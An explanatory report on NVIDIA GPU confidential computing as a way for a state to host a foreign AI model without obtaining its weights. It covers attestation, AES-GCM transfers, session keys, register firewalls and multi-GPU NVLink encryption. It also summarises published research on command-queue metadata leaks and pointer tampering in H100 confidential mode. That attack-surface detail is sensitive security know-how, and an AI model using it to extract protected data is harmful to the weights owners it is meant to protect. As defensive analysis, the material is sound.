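# GPU confidential computing as a way to share the use of AI model weights without releasing them

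## Running a model in another country without handing over its weights

GPU confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, work on secret data without exposing it to the people who operate the machine. NVIDIA offers it on three generations of chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell (which includes the B200), and the newer Rubin. A bank can use it to process customer records in somebody else's data centre. A less familiar use is to run an AI model on servers in a foreign country so that people there can use the model without getting a copy of it.

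A model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful output. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, and much of it is public. Anyone who has the weights and enough GPUs can therefore run the model, retrain it for other purposes, remove the refusals its developer trained into it, and pass it on. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only for copying. That saving keeps growing, because training costs at the frontier have risen by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI research cited by VentureBeat.

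A copy of a model's weights works independently of the original. A licence can forbid further use and a court can order deletion, but nobody can verify that every copy in another country has been deleted. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, someone posted them as a public download. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating.

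An owner who wants foreign users has usually had to either keep the weights at home and answer requests over the internet, or release them. Remote access suits many customers, but not all. Kumar wrote in *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, a 2025 company post, that some customers in the public sector, healthcare and finance had been unable to use Google's Gemini models because of strict rules on where their data may go. A government might also worry that a service run from another country could stop at any time. Confidential computing offers a middle option, in which the owner sends the weights abroad in encrypted form and only the chips process them unencrypted.

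### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Two parts of this problem have had good solutions for decades. Encryption at rest scrambles a file on a disk, so someone who steals the disk can't read the file without the key. Encryption in transit does the same for data sent over a network, such as card numbers sent to an online shop. The harder part is encryption in use, which protects data while a processor is computing with it.

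To load a model, an ordinary server reads the encrypted file from disk and obtains the key. Its central processor (CPU) decrypts the weights into main memory, and the GPU's driver software copies the readable weights across the connection between the two chips into the GPU's own memory. They stay there in readable form for as long as the model is in service, because the GPU uses them for every fragment of text it produces.

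Whoever administers the server can read the model's weights. An administrator controls the operating system and, in a cloud data centre, the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Both run beneath the customer's programs and can read their memory. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this, because the server has already decrypted the weights to run the model. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computing directly on encrypted numbers, but it is still far too slow for a large model.

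A seller's survey suggests that buyers know about the gap. Fortanix (2026), which makes confidential-computing software, reported that 93% of AI leaders understood that traditional encryption does not protect data while an AI system processes it, and that only half could fully verify protection during inference (running a trained model). The figures come from a press release for a product that Fortanix says fills the gap.

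The hardware approach uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter its contents, even with full control of the machine's operating system. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a whole virtual computer, with its own operating system, that runs inside a CPU's TEE. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The GPU equivalent is confidential mode, which closes the GPU's memory to the rest of the server and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM.

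A distant owner needs to know that the protection is switched on, and remote attestation provides a way to check. The chip produces a signed report of which chip it is and what firmware and software it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the contents with an approved list. In NVIDIA's recommended arrangement, the model stays encrypted during this check, and a separate server, the key service, sends the decryption key into protected memory only after the check succeeds. A valid report shows that a genuine chip reported a particular state, but firmware in that state may still contain an undiscovered flaw. NVIDIA's claim that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure" is therefore too strong, because the mathematical proof applies only to the signature.

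The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Confidential computing removes the server's own operating system and hypervisor from it. It still includes the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and the programs inside the confidential VM. In effect, it also includes the companies that design the chips and sign the firmware.

### Three parties and two promises

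When a government hosts a foreign model this way, three parties matter. The weights owner is the developer or state that holds the weights and wants people abroad to use them without copying them. The host state has the servers on its territory and wants lasting use of the model. The maker (NVIDIA for the GPU, Intel or AMD for the CPU) designs the chip and signs its firmware.

Trust is simpler in ordinary cloud computing, where the customer takes most of the risk. It puts its data on an operator's machine and worries that the operator, or someone who has broken into the operator's systems, will look at it. The operator's main risk is that the customer won't pay. Before confidential computing, the customer relied mostly on a contract to protect its data. VentureBeat describes the change as a move from contractual trust to cryptographic checking.

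When a model runs in another country, the weights owner and the host state distrust each other. The host state has the machines in its own buildings, can order the staff to cooperate, and can take as long as it likes to dismantle a server. Physical attacks of this kind have been documented. If the host state's hospitals or ministries come to depend on the model, they could lose access because the owner changes its mind, goes bankrupt, or is ordered by its government to cut them off. Neither side can check the inside of the chips, so both have to trust the chipmaker.

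The weights owner wants assurance that nobody in the host state will copy the weights, while the host state wants assurance that the model will keep running. These are easy to confuse because both concern the same machine, and a sales phrase such as "secure on-premises AI" can mean either. Encryption and attestation were built for secrecy. An attestation report gives the owner evidence about the host state's server, but it gives the host state no evidence about what the owner will do next year. The key service, which decides whether a server receives the key, may well be in the owner's country.

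A single successful extraction permanently breaks the promise to the weights owner, because a copy cannot be recalled. The promise to the host state fails when there is a cut-off, meaning any act or failure outside the state's control that stops the model there. A cut-off may last hours or be permanent, and the host state has to worry about one for as long as it relies on the model.

Host states also have an interest in keeping private what their officials type into the model, and vendors often discuss this. In 2025 NVIDIA advertised "dual-layer protection" that would hide customers' prompts and fine-tuning data and let model owners guard against unauthorised access to the model. Neither layer addresses whether the model stays available.

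### What vendors already offer

Companies have begun to sell something close to this arrangement, though to customers rather than to states. Google moved first among the large developers. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced on 9 April 2025 that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers install in their own buildings. The machines would use NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, and a public preview would follow in the third quarter. Customers could choose a connected version or an air-gapped one, which has no link to the internet or to Google. Google may have chosen NVIDIA hardware partly because of the limits of its own AI chips, the TPUs, which did not yet support confidential computing when elsiejang1 wrote the newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

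The terms of sale affect what a host state can be promised. *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025), from the server maker Dell, describes a flat licence per server instead of a charge for each use, and promises customers complete control over data residency, network policies and security protocols. However, Google deploys the whole software stack, including the model, and supplies the updates, and customers arrange their Gemini subscription with Google. The customer therefore controls its data and network, but gets the model through a commercial relationship that either side can end.

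On 27 August 2025, Google announced general availability of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, but only for the air-gapped version. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that the connected version entered preview, meaning customers could try it before Google treated it as finished.

According to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*, early adopters of on-premises Gemini included three Singaporean agencies: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency, which serves the country's police and other security services. Enterprise AI World's *Google Cloud Announces Gemini is Available on Google Distributed Cloud* credits the same agencies only with "initial feedback". Neither article establishes that the agencies run Gemini in confidential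 mode. Even so, Singapore is the closest public example of a host state using an American developer's closed model on its own premises.

The version that pairs newer Gemini models with Blackwell's confidential mode was still in preview in spring 2026. NVIDIA announced the preview, on Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, at Google's Cloud Next conference. In May, at Dell's annual conference, NVIDIA described Gemini 3.0 as "now available in preview" on Dell's PowerEdge XE9780 servers. Dell's *Choice Without Compromise* specifies Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's smaller, faster line, so customers may not get Google's strongest model. The trade press mostly relayed the announcement. Computer Weekly's *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres* says the Gemini models run on Dell servers "now", while Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era* says the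 two companies are "collaborating to bring" them there.

NVIDIA's Cloud Next announcement lists prompts and fine-tuning data as what stays hidden, including from "the infrastructure operators". On a customer's own premises, the operator is the customer or its contractor. Encryption against the operator then matters most to Google, because its weights are in a building it does not control. Dell is more open about this and advertises protection "in use" for proprietary weights as well as for data.

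SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, is the other forerunner, but its status is less clear. In May 2026 NVIDIA wrote that the company "will also bring" its latest models to Dell's on-premises systems, with confidential computing to protect the weights. Dell gave no date. By 13 November 2026, NVIDIA wrote on its product page that Dell and SpaceXAI "use" confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect weights and data. The page names no customer or model version, so the change to the present tense is weak evidence that anyone outside the two companies is running Grok this way.

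Other companies also made offers in 2026. In April the cloud firm Cirrascale (2026) began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud to enterprises and public bodies from its own data centres, which puts a third company between Google and the user. Fortanix claimed in October that customers could run proprietary frontier models on site, even without a network connection, at no risk to the owner's intellectual property. It listed the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research body, as a supporter, but this does not mean that the institute has deployed the product. Two days later NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a developer run its model on a dedicated server in someone else's data centre and manage the software itself. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), the Canadian developer Cohere plans to build it into its Model Vault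 service. The owner of the weights would then be a firm from outside the United States, though the chips would still be American.

Only one of these vendors' statements comes close to the promise to the host state. *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (Tarre, 2026) reported in August that Google says it cannot remotely shut down the air-gapped version. Google presented it as an answer to customers who fear dependence on foreign suppliers and geopolitical disruption. The statement covers only remote shutdown by Google, and leaves open what happens when a subscription lapses or a part fails, and what the maker can do. The connected version runs on software that Google manages throughout its life. Air-gapped Google systems are also spreading to other governments' territory. TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* describes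 one in India that the telecoms company Airtel runs with its own staff for defence and government users. Isolation from the internet protects the customer's data and prevents Google from reaching the machine remotely, but it does not stop people in the building from reading the weights, which is what confidential mode is for.

### An example: 400 gigabytes in state B

Suppose a developer in state A owns a model with 400 billion parameters and stores each in one byte, a common way to save memory when serving a model. The weights take up 400 gigabytes (GB). State B wants its ministries to use the model on its own soil and buys one server with eight B200 GPUs. Split evenly, the weights take up 50 GB per GPU, well within a B200's memory, which leaves room for the working data of many simultaneous conversations. NVIDIA supports confidential mode across up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 boards and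 encrypts the links between them, so the whole model fits inside one protected machine.

On an ordinary server, an administrator in state B who found the weights readable in memory could send all 400 GB over a 10-gigabit line in a little over five minutes. In confidential mode, the developer instead ships an encrypted file, which state B may store and back up freely. State B's server starts a confidential VM and sends its attestation report to a key service, which releases the decryption key, typically 32 bytes long, if the report passes. State B would thus hold the entire encrypted model from the first day and lack only the key. The developer needs the key never to leave the chips in readable form, but state B needs its server to receive it again after every restart, including after a power cut three years later, when relations with state A may have worsened.

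## How an H100 and its processor keep weights encrypted outside the chips

State B's server now has the encrypted 400-gigabyte file on its disk and the key to decrypt it inside a confidential VM. Before the model can answer a question, the weights must move from the disk to the GPUs through main memory and wiring that state B's administrators control. Most of the public detail about this process concerns the H100, the first GPU with a full confidential mode. Blackwell GPUs largely follow the same design.

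NVIDIA publishes overviews of confidential mode but leaves much of the mechanism undocumented. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (MLSys 2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to work out the undocumented parts. They added logging to the public portion of NVIDIA's driver code and recorded which part of the GPU handled each message. For the closed software, they replaced libraries it calls, including the OpenSSL encryption library, with altered versions that logged the calls. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They could not observe the firmware running inside the GPU, so their account of what each part does is partly inference.

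### The route from disk to GPU

For example, a block of 4,096 one-byte weights starts out on disk, encrypted with the weights owner's key. The disk is outside the trusted computing base, and the CPU keeps outside devices from accessing the confidential VM's private memory. The disk therefore delivers the encrypted block to an area of main memory that the VM shares with the rest of the server. Software in the VM copies the block into private memory and decrypts it there.

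Private memory is a protected part of the server's ordinary memory chips, which a technician can pull out or probe. The CPU's memory controller therefore encrypts data going out to those chips and decrypts data coming back. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, with a temporary key that belongs to that VM alone. Programs in the VM work with readable weights, but the weights are readable only inside the processor chip. A probe on the memory chips picks up ciphertext, the scrambled output of the cipher.

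A GPU normally fetches data from main memory by itself (direct memory access), but in confidential mode it can't reach the VM's private memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the workaround. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the block again, this time with a session key that it shares with the GPU, and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a "bounce buffer", in the shared part of main memory. A copy engine, a unit of the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on cards. The engine checks that nobody has changed the data, decrypts it, and writes it into the compute protected region, the part of the GPU's memory that confidential mode closes to the host.

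An administrator can copy the staging buffer, and a technician can record the traffic on a PCIe connector with a bus analyser, a common debugging tool, but both get only ciphertext. Once the block arrives in the GPU's memory, it is unencrypted and stays that way until the software unloads the model or the GPU resets.

Blackwell GPUs can in principle skip the staging buffer. A PCIe feature named IDE encrypts the link using hardware at each end, and a companion protocol, TDISP, lets the GPU access the VM's private memory. The CPU, GPU, firmware, drivers and any switch between the CPU and GPU must all support this. According to the release notes that NVIDIA (2025) issued in the same month as the white paper, the single-GPU modes for both Hopper and the Blackwell B200 still used a staging buffer. Gu and colleagues concluded from the notes for a later driver, version 590, that both generations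 still did. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption only in version 6.19, in February 2026. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of how fast language models run on Blackwell GPUs with Intel TDX, also describes transfers through staging buffers. State B's server would probably load its weights through a staging buffer too.

### How the cipher and its counters work

Between the VM and the GPU, NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES works on pieces of 16 bytes, so the 4,096-byte block has 256 of them. For each piece, the sender runs AES on a counter and combines the result with the data:

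C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV, i)

Here P_i is the i-th piece of plaintext, C_i is the matching ciphertext and K is the session key. The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or, which flips a bit of the data wherever the AES output has a 1. The initialisation vector (IV) is a 96-bit number that must be different for every message under the same key. The receiver computes the same AES output and applies ⊕ again, which undoes the flips and leaves the plaintext.

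If two messages were encrypted with the same key and IV, their AES outputs would be identical and would cancel when the ciphertexts were XORed, giving C_i ⊕ C′_i = P_i ⊕ P′_i. An eavesdropper who knew one plaintext, such as a block from a published model, could then compute the other. Keeping the weights secret on the PCIe link therefore requires that the key stay secret and that no IV be reused with it.

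This kind of encryption doesn't stop tampering, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. An attacker who couldn't read the weights could still corrupt them without anyone noticing. To detect this, AES-GCM adds an authentication tag, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver computes its own tag and rejects the block if the two differ.

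A valid tag alone wouldn't prevent a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. NVIDIA prevents this by deriving the IV from a message count that each side keeps for itself. Suppose the VM encrypts a block at count 41. The GPU decrypts it at count 41 and moves on to 42. If an administrator puts the old ciphertext back into the staging buffer, the GPU tries to decrypt it at count 42, the tags don't match, and the transfer fails. Messages that arrive out of order fail in the same way. The GPU never takes the count from the incoming message, so an attacker can't supply a false one.

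A 96-bit counter has about 8 × 10^28 values. Loading 400 GB in blocks of 4,096 bytes would use about 98 million of them, so the counter won't run out in practice. But the cipher's guarantee weakens as one key encrypts more data, and NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically under a policy that users can change. When NVIDIA first released the H100's confidential mode for general use, it promised confidentiality only up to the limits of the US government's standard for AES-GCM (NVIDIA, 2024).

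### Four kinds of engine inside the GPU

Several small processors inside the GPU, separate from the cores that do the model's arithmetic, handle the protection. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor initialises the chip, allocates resources and carries out commands from the driver. In confidential mode it also performs the GPU's side of the key exchange with the VM.

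SEC2, the Secure Processor, sets up the protected region of memory, erases data that the driver has finished with, and checks the signatures on some of the commands that start work. It also appears to produce the signed report for remote attestation. SEC2 can decrypt data and check signatures, but it can't encrypt, so some of its replies to the driver go out unprotected. The copy engines move bulk data, including the weights, and have AES hardware for both encryption and decryption.

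NVIDIA's engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation and the switch into confidential mode, but the company's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues found evidence for SEC2 and suspected that NVIDIA had moved the work from one processor to the other between designs. They argue that the choice doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. The conflicting accounts do make the design harder for an outsider to audit.

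Restricting what leaves the GPU's protected memory matters as much to the weights owner as encrypting what enters it. Once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, the hardware blocks it from all other memory, and any attempt to access that memory causes a fault. Copy engines may write outside the protected region, but their hardware encrypts the data as it leaves. NVIDIA adapted the idea from an older feature that keeps decoded films from leaking out of a graphics card. These restrictions don't protect against the VM's own software, which has the session keys and is allowed to copy the weights back and decrypt them. The owner therefore has to know what software the VM is running, which is one purpose of remote attestation.

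### Starting up in order

When the GPU powers on, each engine must be running genuine firmware before it can verify the next. According to an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum, the sequence starts with a separate security chip made by the firm Microchip, on boards that have one, then continues through the Foundation Security Processor and the GPU System Processor to SEC2. The Microchip chip and a permanent program built into the GPU both check the Foundation Security Processor's firmware.

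The System Processor's firmware arrives with the driver, so it has to cross memory that the host can alter. Gu and colleagues traced how the GPU deals with this:

1. The driver puts two firmware images, a small loader and the main program, in unprotected memory. It sends the Foundation Security Processor the loader's address, along with its hashes (short fingerprints of a file), public keys and signatures.
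2. The Foundation Security Processor copies the loader and checks NVIDIA's signature on it.
3. The loader reserves memory inside the GPU, copies the main program into it, checks that program as well, and starts it.

In both checks, the GPU copies the firmware image before verifying it, so a host that alters the original after the copy doesn't change what runs. State B therefore can't load doctored firmware to read out the weights. It also can't run its own replacement firmware if NVIDIA stops supplying updates, because the GPU accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA.

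State B's administrators can switch off confidential mode from the host with NVIDIA's tools, which change a setting stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU. But the change takes effect only after a reset, which deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can access it. The H100 would then be running without confidential mode and hold no weights, and the key service should refuse to send it the file key.

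### Forty-four session keys

The VM and the GPU need a shared secret before they can encrypt anything, but the host can watch the PCIe link, which is their only connection. They use SPDM, an industry protocol that lets hardware components authenticate each other and set up encrypted sessions. SPDM relies on a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, both sides use a public number g. The driver in the VM picks a secret number a and sends g^a, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Each side can then compute g^(ab), but an eavesdropper who has recorded both messages has no practical way to do so.

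The key exchange alone doesn't stop a hostile host from posing as the GPU to the VM and as the VM to the GPU. The VM prevents this by checking the GPU's certificate, whose chain of signatures leads back to NVIDIA.

The driver and the GPU derive all the other keys from this one secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on an H100:

| GPU engine | What the keys protect | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor | Management commands and replies | 2 |
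| GPU System Processor | Memory transfers with the driver | 2 |
| GPU System Processor | Reports of memory faults | 2 |
| SEC2 | Encrypted data and signed commands, separately for applications and for the operating system | 4 |
| SEC2 | Commands that erase memory | 2 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk copies, with four keys per engine | 32 |

For each copy engine, applications and the VM's operating system each have their own pair of keys, one for traffic to the GPU and one for traffic back. Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. For example, the key that protects a fault report can't decrypt weights. Several channels can share a copy engine and its keys, but each keeps its own counters, so the design has to ensure that no two channels produce the same IV.

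The keys last only as long as the session. If the driver shuts down, they disappear, and the GPU won't negotiate new ones until it has reset and erased its memory. NVIDIA supplies a background program that keeps the driver loaded so that idle periods don't end the session. After a restart the GPU's memory is empty, so state B's server needs the file key again.

### A firewall around readable weights

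The weights stay in plaintext in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to the GPU's processor. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on making weights harder to steal from HBM, describes the protection on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as access control, meaning the hardware restricts who may read the memory but doesn't encrypt the stored data. *CloakLM* argues that decrypting the weights on every read would slow the GPU down too much.

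The CPU, unlike the GPU, encrypts its memory, which is on separate modules with exposed contacts. The GPU's HBM chips are sealed in the same package as the GPU, with no socket where someone could insert a recording device. NVIDIA considers this enough against common physical tools, and its white paper lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Gu and colleagues describe one such attack, in which someone opens the package and probes the memory inside. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That may reassure a cloud customer more than an owner whose weights are on chips belonging to a foreign state, which could afford to ruin several.

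*SoK*, a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues of 51 designs for protecting GPUs and other accelerators, found that many also had no memory encryption and couldn't withstand physical attacks.

A firewall protects the plaintext weights from software on the host. A server normally controls a PCIe card through ranges of memory addresses. One range maps to the card's registers, small storage cells that hold its settings and status, and another maps to the card's memory. Administrators of an ordinary server can read and change both. Confidential mode blocks access through these addresses to the protected region of memory and to most of the registers.

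To measure the effect, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register window, about 4.2 million four-byte fields. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the fields returned a value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error, and 1,042 fields, or 0.02%, still returned a value.

The 99.78% figure slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of the fields returned no value in normal mode either. The number of fields that did return a value fell from roughly 333,000 to 1,042, a cut of about 99.7%. Some of those 1,042 have ordinary uses, because a data centre needs to manage the card even when it can't see the work. NVIDIA hasn't published what all of them do, and the researchers asked it to explain them and why it needs them. Their program only read the registers, so it doesn't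 show which ones a host could still write to.

Confidential mode also limits other ways of observing the GPU. Most servers have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians operate the machine remotely. With the mode on, this controller can read little more than the card's health. The GPU disables its hardware debugging port and the performance counters that developers use to tune programs, since both could reveal what the chip is doing. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but the attestation report shows this, and an owner's key service could refuse to release the weights to such a machine.

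### What leaks between the CPU and the GPU

Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data crosses PCIe and checked each for anything a hostile host could read or change. Their server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, though they could attach only one GPU to a confidential VM. They used NVIDIA driver versions 550 and 570. The results don't cover Blackwell, Intel's TDX or later drivers.

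The worst leak was on the path that carries management commands between the driver and the GPU System Processor. The software encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the rest of the queue unencrypted, including its headers, its pointers and a table of addresses. The table's first entry is its own address, so an attacker can easily find it by scanning memory in steps of 4,096 bytes for a location that contains its own address. The attacker can then follow the commands as they pass and sometimes infer a command's type from the number of pieces it occupies.

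The host can also change the pointers that mark the next command to read or write. The researchers concluded that this could reorder, repeat or drop commands. They showed the exposed fields in a memory dump but reported no working attack that made the GPU run commands in the wrong order. NVIDIA's counters should make a repeated or reordered message fail its check. If the counters work on this path as the white paper describes, tampering might only halt the GPU, which a host can do anyway by cutting its power. The researchers' paper doesn't settle whether tampering could do more.

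Memory transfers between the driver and the System Processor leaked less. The researchers logged 4,394 of them over the life of one VM and found that transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. A host that timed the traffic could learn roughly how much data was moving, but not its contents. The path for memory-fault reports exposed one pointer, which moves whenever the GPU logs a fault. Faults are rare, and the researchers rated the risk as low.

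Most of the remaining problems involved SEC2. Unified virtual memory, a feature that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory, uses a SEC2 channel at startup. The commands on that channel are signed, but the list that points to them and the signals that report their completion are unprotected. An attacker could point SEC2 at a forged command, but SEC2 should reject it because it lacks a valid signature. After startup, other channels do the regular work, and they either keep their queues inside the GPU or encrypt what they put in shared memory.

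Memory erasure has the same weakness. SEC2 authenticates each erase command, but the host can read the commands and tamper with the signal that an erasure has finished. In principle, a false signal could lead the driver to treat memory as clean too early. Any leftover weights would still be inside the protected region, which the GPU wipes during a reset before the host can see it. Newer drivers have separate keys for erasure, one of which was still unused when the researchers looked. They suspect NVIDIA plans to encrypt these commands later.

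On these five paths, the researchers found exposed commands, addresses, sizes, timing and signals, but reported no readable weights. Weights normally take the sixth path, and the researchers rate both its secrecy and its integrity as unknown. This path belongs to CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which programs use the GPU. CUDA's main components are closed-source, and they copy data and launch programs without going through the driver code that the researchers could inspect.

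There is still good indirect evidence that the weights cross in encrypted form. NVIDIA's documents describe it, and the researchers saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' session keys and use OpenSSL for cryptographic work. A simple direct test, which the paper doesn't report running, would be to load a file with known contents and search the shared memory for those contents during loading. A weights owner who doesn't want to rely on NVIDIA's account could run this test on its own machine before sending anything abroad.

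The researchers disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team before publishing. They advised NVIDIA to encrypt the exposed queue data and hide the differences in timing. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have responded publicly. As of the end of August 2026, its acknowledgements page for people who report flaws listed none of the eight researchers in its entries since 2022, but that doesn't show whether NVIDIA has fixed anything.

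For the weights owner, these leaks are a much smaller problem than unencrypted traffic would be. Earlier researchers had reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe connections of unprotected machines. A host limited to these leaks might learn when the model is busy, or something about the kind of work it is doing. The paper does not demonstrate an attack that extracts the weights through the command queues. Such an attack would have to turn tampering into a program that copies data out of the protected region, and get past the signature checks and the encryption on exit.

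Breaking into the confidential VM would be far more damaging, because the VM has the file key, the decrypted weights on their way to the GPU, its own copies of the session keys, and full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who takes over the VM has in effect defeated the GPU's protection as well. They cite several published flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX, which AMD and Intel have to fix through firmware updates.

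## How the protection extends to many GPUs

One GPU can protect a small model, but state B's model takes up 400 GB. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory each. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a study from the company Confidential.ai. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would still leave 200 GB, too much for one B200. State B therefore has to split the model across several GPUs, which have to exchange data while it runs.

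### What passes between the chips

Suppose one layer of the model multiplies a matrix of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x. With eight GPUs, the serving software can cut W into eight blocks of columns and x into eight matching pieces. GPU number j computes W_j x_j, and the layer's output is the sum:

y = W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2 + … + W_8 x_8

The GPUs have to exchange and add up their partial results before the next layer can start, and they repeat this at every layer for every fragment of text. The traffic runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches.

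Each GPU can load its own share of the weights over PCIe, so the weights need not cross NVLink. But the partial results depend on the weights, and an eavesdropper who knew enough different inputs x_j and saw the partial result for each could solve a set of linear equations for W_j. This is much harder with real models, since x_j often stays inside the GPU and goes through a nonlinear step first. Some serving software also copies weights from one GPU to another to balance the load, which does send them over NVLink.

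### Hopper: one GPU, or eight with unencrypted links

NVIDIA first offered Hopper's confidential mode with one GPU per confidential VM. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, one server can run several such VMs, but GPUs in different VMs can't exchange data directly. An eight-GPU H100 server set up this way could run eight separate models of less than 80 GB each, but not state B's model.

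NVIDIA normally places NVLink and the NVSwitches outside the trust boundary, so a GPU must encrypt whatever it sends to another GPU. On Hopper, the copy engines do this encryption, and passing data through one at each end slows down models whose GPUs exchange data constantly. NVIDIA's protected-PCIe mode avoids this step by treating NVLink as trusted and sending the data over it in plaintext.

The mode gives all eight GPUs and four NVSwitches on a board to a single confidential VM, so no other customer's VM has a GPU on those links. The CPU still exchanges encrypted data with the GPUs through a staging buffer, and the GPUs' firewalls against the host stay on. State B's model would take up 50 GB of each H100's 80 GB. NVIDIA made the mode generally available with version 570 of its driver. It works only on air-cooled HGX boards, which are NVIDIA's eight-GPU server boards. NVIDIA's *Release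 Notes* for Confidential Containers, a design that runs applications in small protected VMs, list the mode for both the H100 and the H200.

Protected PCIe leaves NVLink data open to physical attack, as a reply confirmed in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply suggested that attackers might struggle to obtain equipment that decodes NVLink, because the technology is proprietary. A state that hosts the server could pay engineers to build that equipment.

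The mode also can't replace its session keys while the VM is running, so users who want new keys have to shut the VM down and start it again. NVIDIA warns that someone with administrator or physical access could collect ciphertext and try to break it or the key. NVIDIA also says the VM can run out of initialisation vectors, after which transfers fail and the application crashes. That is surprising for a 96-bit counter. The software may be using only part of the counter's range, but the notes don't give a reason.

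Restarting protects the weights owner, but state B's server needs the file key again after each restart. The more often the owner requires fresh session keys, the more often state B needs the owner's cooperation.

### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink, so data no longer has to pass through the copy engines. A reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, describes encryption at or near the link's full speed. In state B's server, one B200 would encrypt partial results before sending them, and only the receiving GPU would decrypt them.

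Customers got multi-GPU support on Blackwell later than NVIDIA's overview suggested. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described eight Blackwell GPUs working inside one confidential VM with encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes still limited the B200 to one GPU per VM and called the limit temporary. By July 2026, NVIDIA's blog post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed support for up to eight GPUs on the HGX B200 and B300.

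Asad and Grunseid, who are outside NVIDIA, have also run the eight-GPU mode, using B200s with Intel TDX and driver version 595. One of their models, Qwen3.5, has 397 billion parameters stored in an 8-bit format, which makes it almost exactly the size of state B's model. They measured speed and assumed the system was secure, so their results don't show that the encryption would resist an attacker.

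Their paper describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory too, which conflicts with *CloakLM*'s description of them as plaintext behind access controls. One Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, does encrypt data passing between the GPU and its external memory chips, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The same notes list support for only one of these GPUs per VM.

Confidential mode also blocks multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the NVSwitch delivers a copy to several others. Without it, a GPU with a result for seven others may have to send it seven times. Asad and Grunseid give the example of a routine in FlashInfer, a library for running language models, that combines summing partial results with the next step of the calculation. In confidential mode, the software has to use a version of the routine without multicast.

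Encryption may be one reason multicast is blocked, since a switch can't usefully copy one ciphertext to GPUs that hold different keys. But it can't be the only reason, because NVIDIA also lists multicast as unsupported in Hopper's protected-PCIe mode, where NVLink traffic is plaintext. Losing multicast reduces speed but doesn't expose the weights.

### Direct access to the VM's memory

With encrypted NVLink, data moving between the CPU and the GPUs still passes through a staging buffer in shared memory. Hardware support called TEE-I/O lets a device read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

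It combines IDE's link encryption with TDISP, under which a VM accepts a device in four steps:

1. Trusted firmware or software on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and sets up the keys for IDE.
2. The GPU locks the settings of the interface that the VM will use. If the host changes those settings later, the interface leaves its protected state.
3. The VM checks the GPU's identity and its report of those settings, then accepts or refuses the device.
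4. If the VM accepts, the CPU allows the GPU to access the VM's private memory.

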